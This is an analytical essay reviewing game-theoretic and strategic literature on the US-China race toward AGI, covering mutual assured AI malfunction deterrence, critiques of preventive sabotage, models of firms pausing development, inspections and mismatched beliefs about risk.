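*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes using the threat of attack to create stability, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If each superpower knows that a bid for sole control of superintelligence will provoke sabotage, neither should try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes measures that escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories, and suggests that the world may drift into MAIM by default.

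The decision to attack a rival's AGI project depends heavily on the probability of AGI, because the attacker suffers the large harm of war even if the project would have failed anyway. Suppose that domination by a rival is a loss of 50 for a country, war is a loss of 20, and an attack has an even chance of stopping the rival's project. Attacking then makes sense only if the country thinks the rival, left alone, is more than 80 percent likely to dominate it. Low estimates therefore protect against preventive war, unless leaders follow Cheney's one percent doctrine, but this protection weakens as AGI appears to get closer.

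Mazarr has other objections to MAIM besides his doubts about finding the right moment to attack. He argues that neither superpower could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack came might also be able to prevent it, which would give each country a reason to move faster. And MAIM relies on a permanent readiness to strike first, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless.

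Stability would also require each country to see what the other is building and be able to sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, see some merit in deterrence because it would slow both countries. But they warn that covert sabotage may stop working as AI projects become better protected. Countries would then have only missiles left, which would make the balance dangerously unstable. Even a stable balance would not stop a country from building a misaligned system that its rivals had failed to notice.

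In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that sabotage can become normal. In the first of Root's models, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Repetition helped in the RAND model with a grim trigger, so its effect depends on what else countries can do to each other. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

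Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all stronger defences, including dispersed data centres and better-protected infrastructure. A promise alone would do little between countries that distrust each other, but stronger defences would reduce what either could gain by attacking, even if it did not believe the other's promise.

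### Firms, inspectors and beliefs

RAND's model assumes that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI. In late 2026 this is only partly true. The US government delayed Anthropic's models for 19 days in June, but Anthropic itself chose to postpone its next training run, and Chinese developers appear keener on AGI than their government. So even if the two presidents agreed to hold back, their companies might not.

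*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the companies directly. It opens with a conversation at Davos in January, in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the model, two firms keep improving their technology, and disaster strikes if the leader crosses an unknown threshold. A firm that stops can keep earning money from what it has already built. When the risk is high compared with the extra profit, each firm wants to stop if, and only if, the other does.

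If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The result also depends on how much the firms trust each other. When each thinks the other is probably a fanatic who will never stop, every stable outcome ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

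Fudenberg and Koh's finding about fast news is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger, because the two concern different kinds of information. Knowing that a rival is slightly ahead tempts a developer to cut corners, while knowing that the rival has stopped makes stopping safer. Good inspections would therefore confirm that a laboratory had stopped without revealing how advanced its models were. Even fast detection can backfire at middling levels of trust, because each firm may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop.

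The simple models also leave out the military secrets that inspections can expose. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms-control treaties are rare mainly because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals too many of these secrets.

Finally, RAND assumes that both countries agree about the danger and the odds of AGI. Suppose that, in the payoff table, Washington rates the harm from a race at 3 and Beijing rates it at 1. Washington would hold back if Beijing did, but Beijing's lower estimate leads it to race whatever Washington does, so Washington races too.

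Mistaken beliefs about the other side can have the same effect. If both governments put the cost at 3 but each thinks the other puts it at 1, both will race, although each would have kept an agreement. If the governments told each other frankly what they fear, restraint could become possible without any change in the technology.
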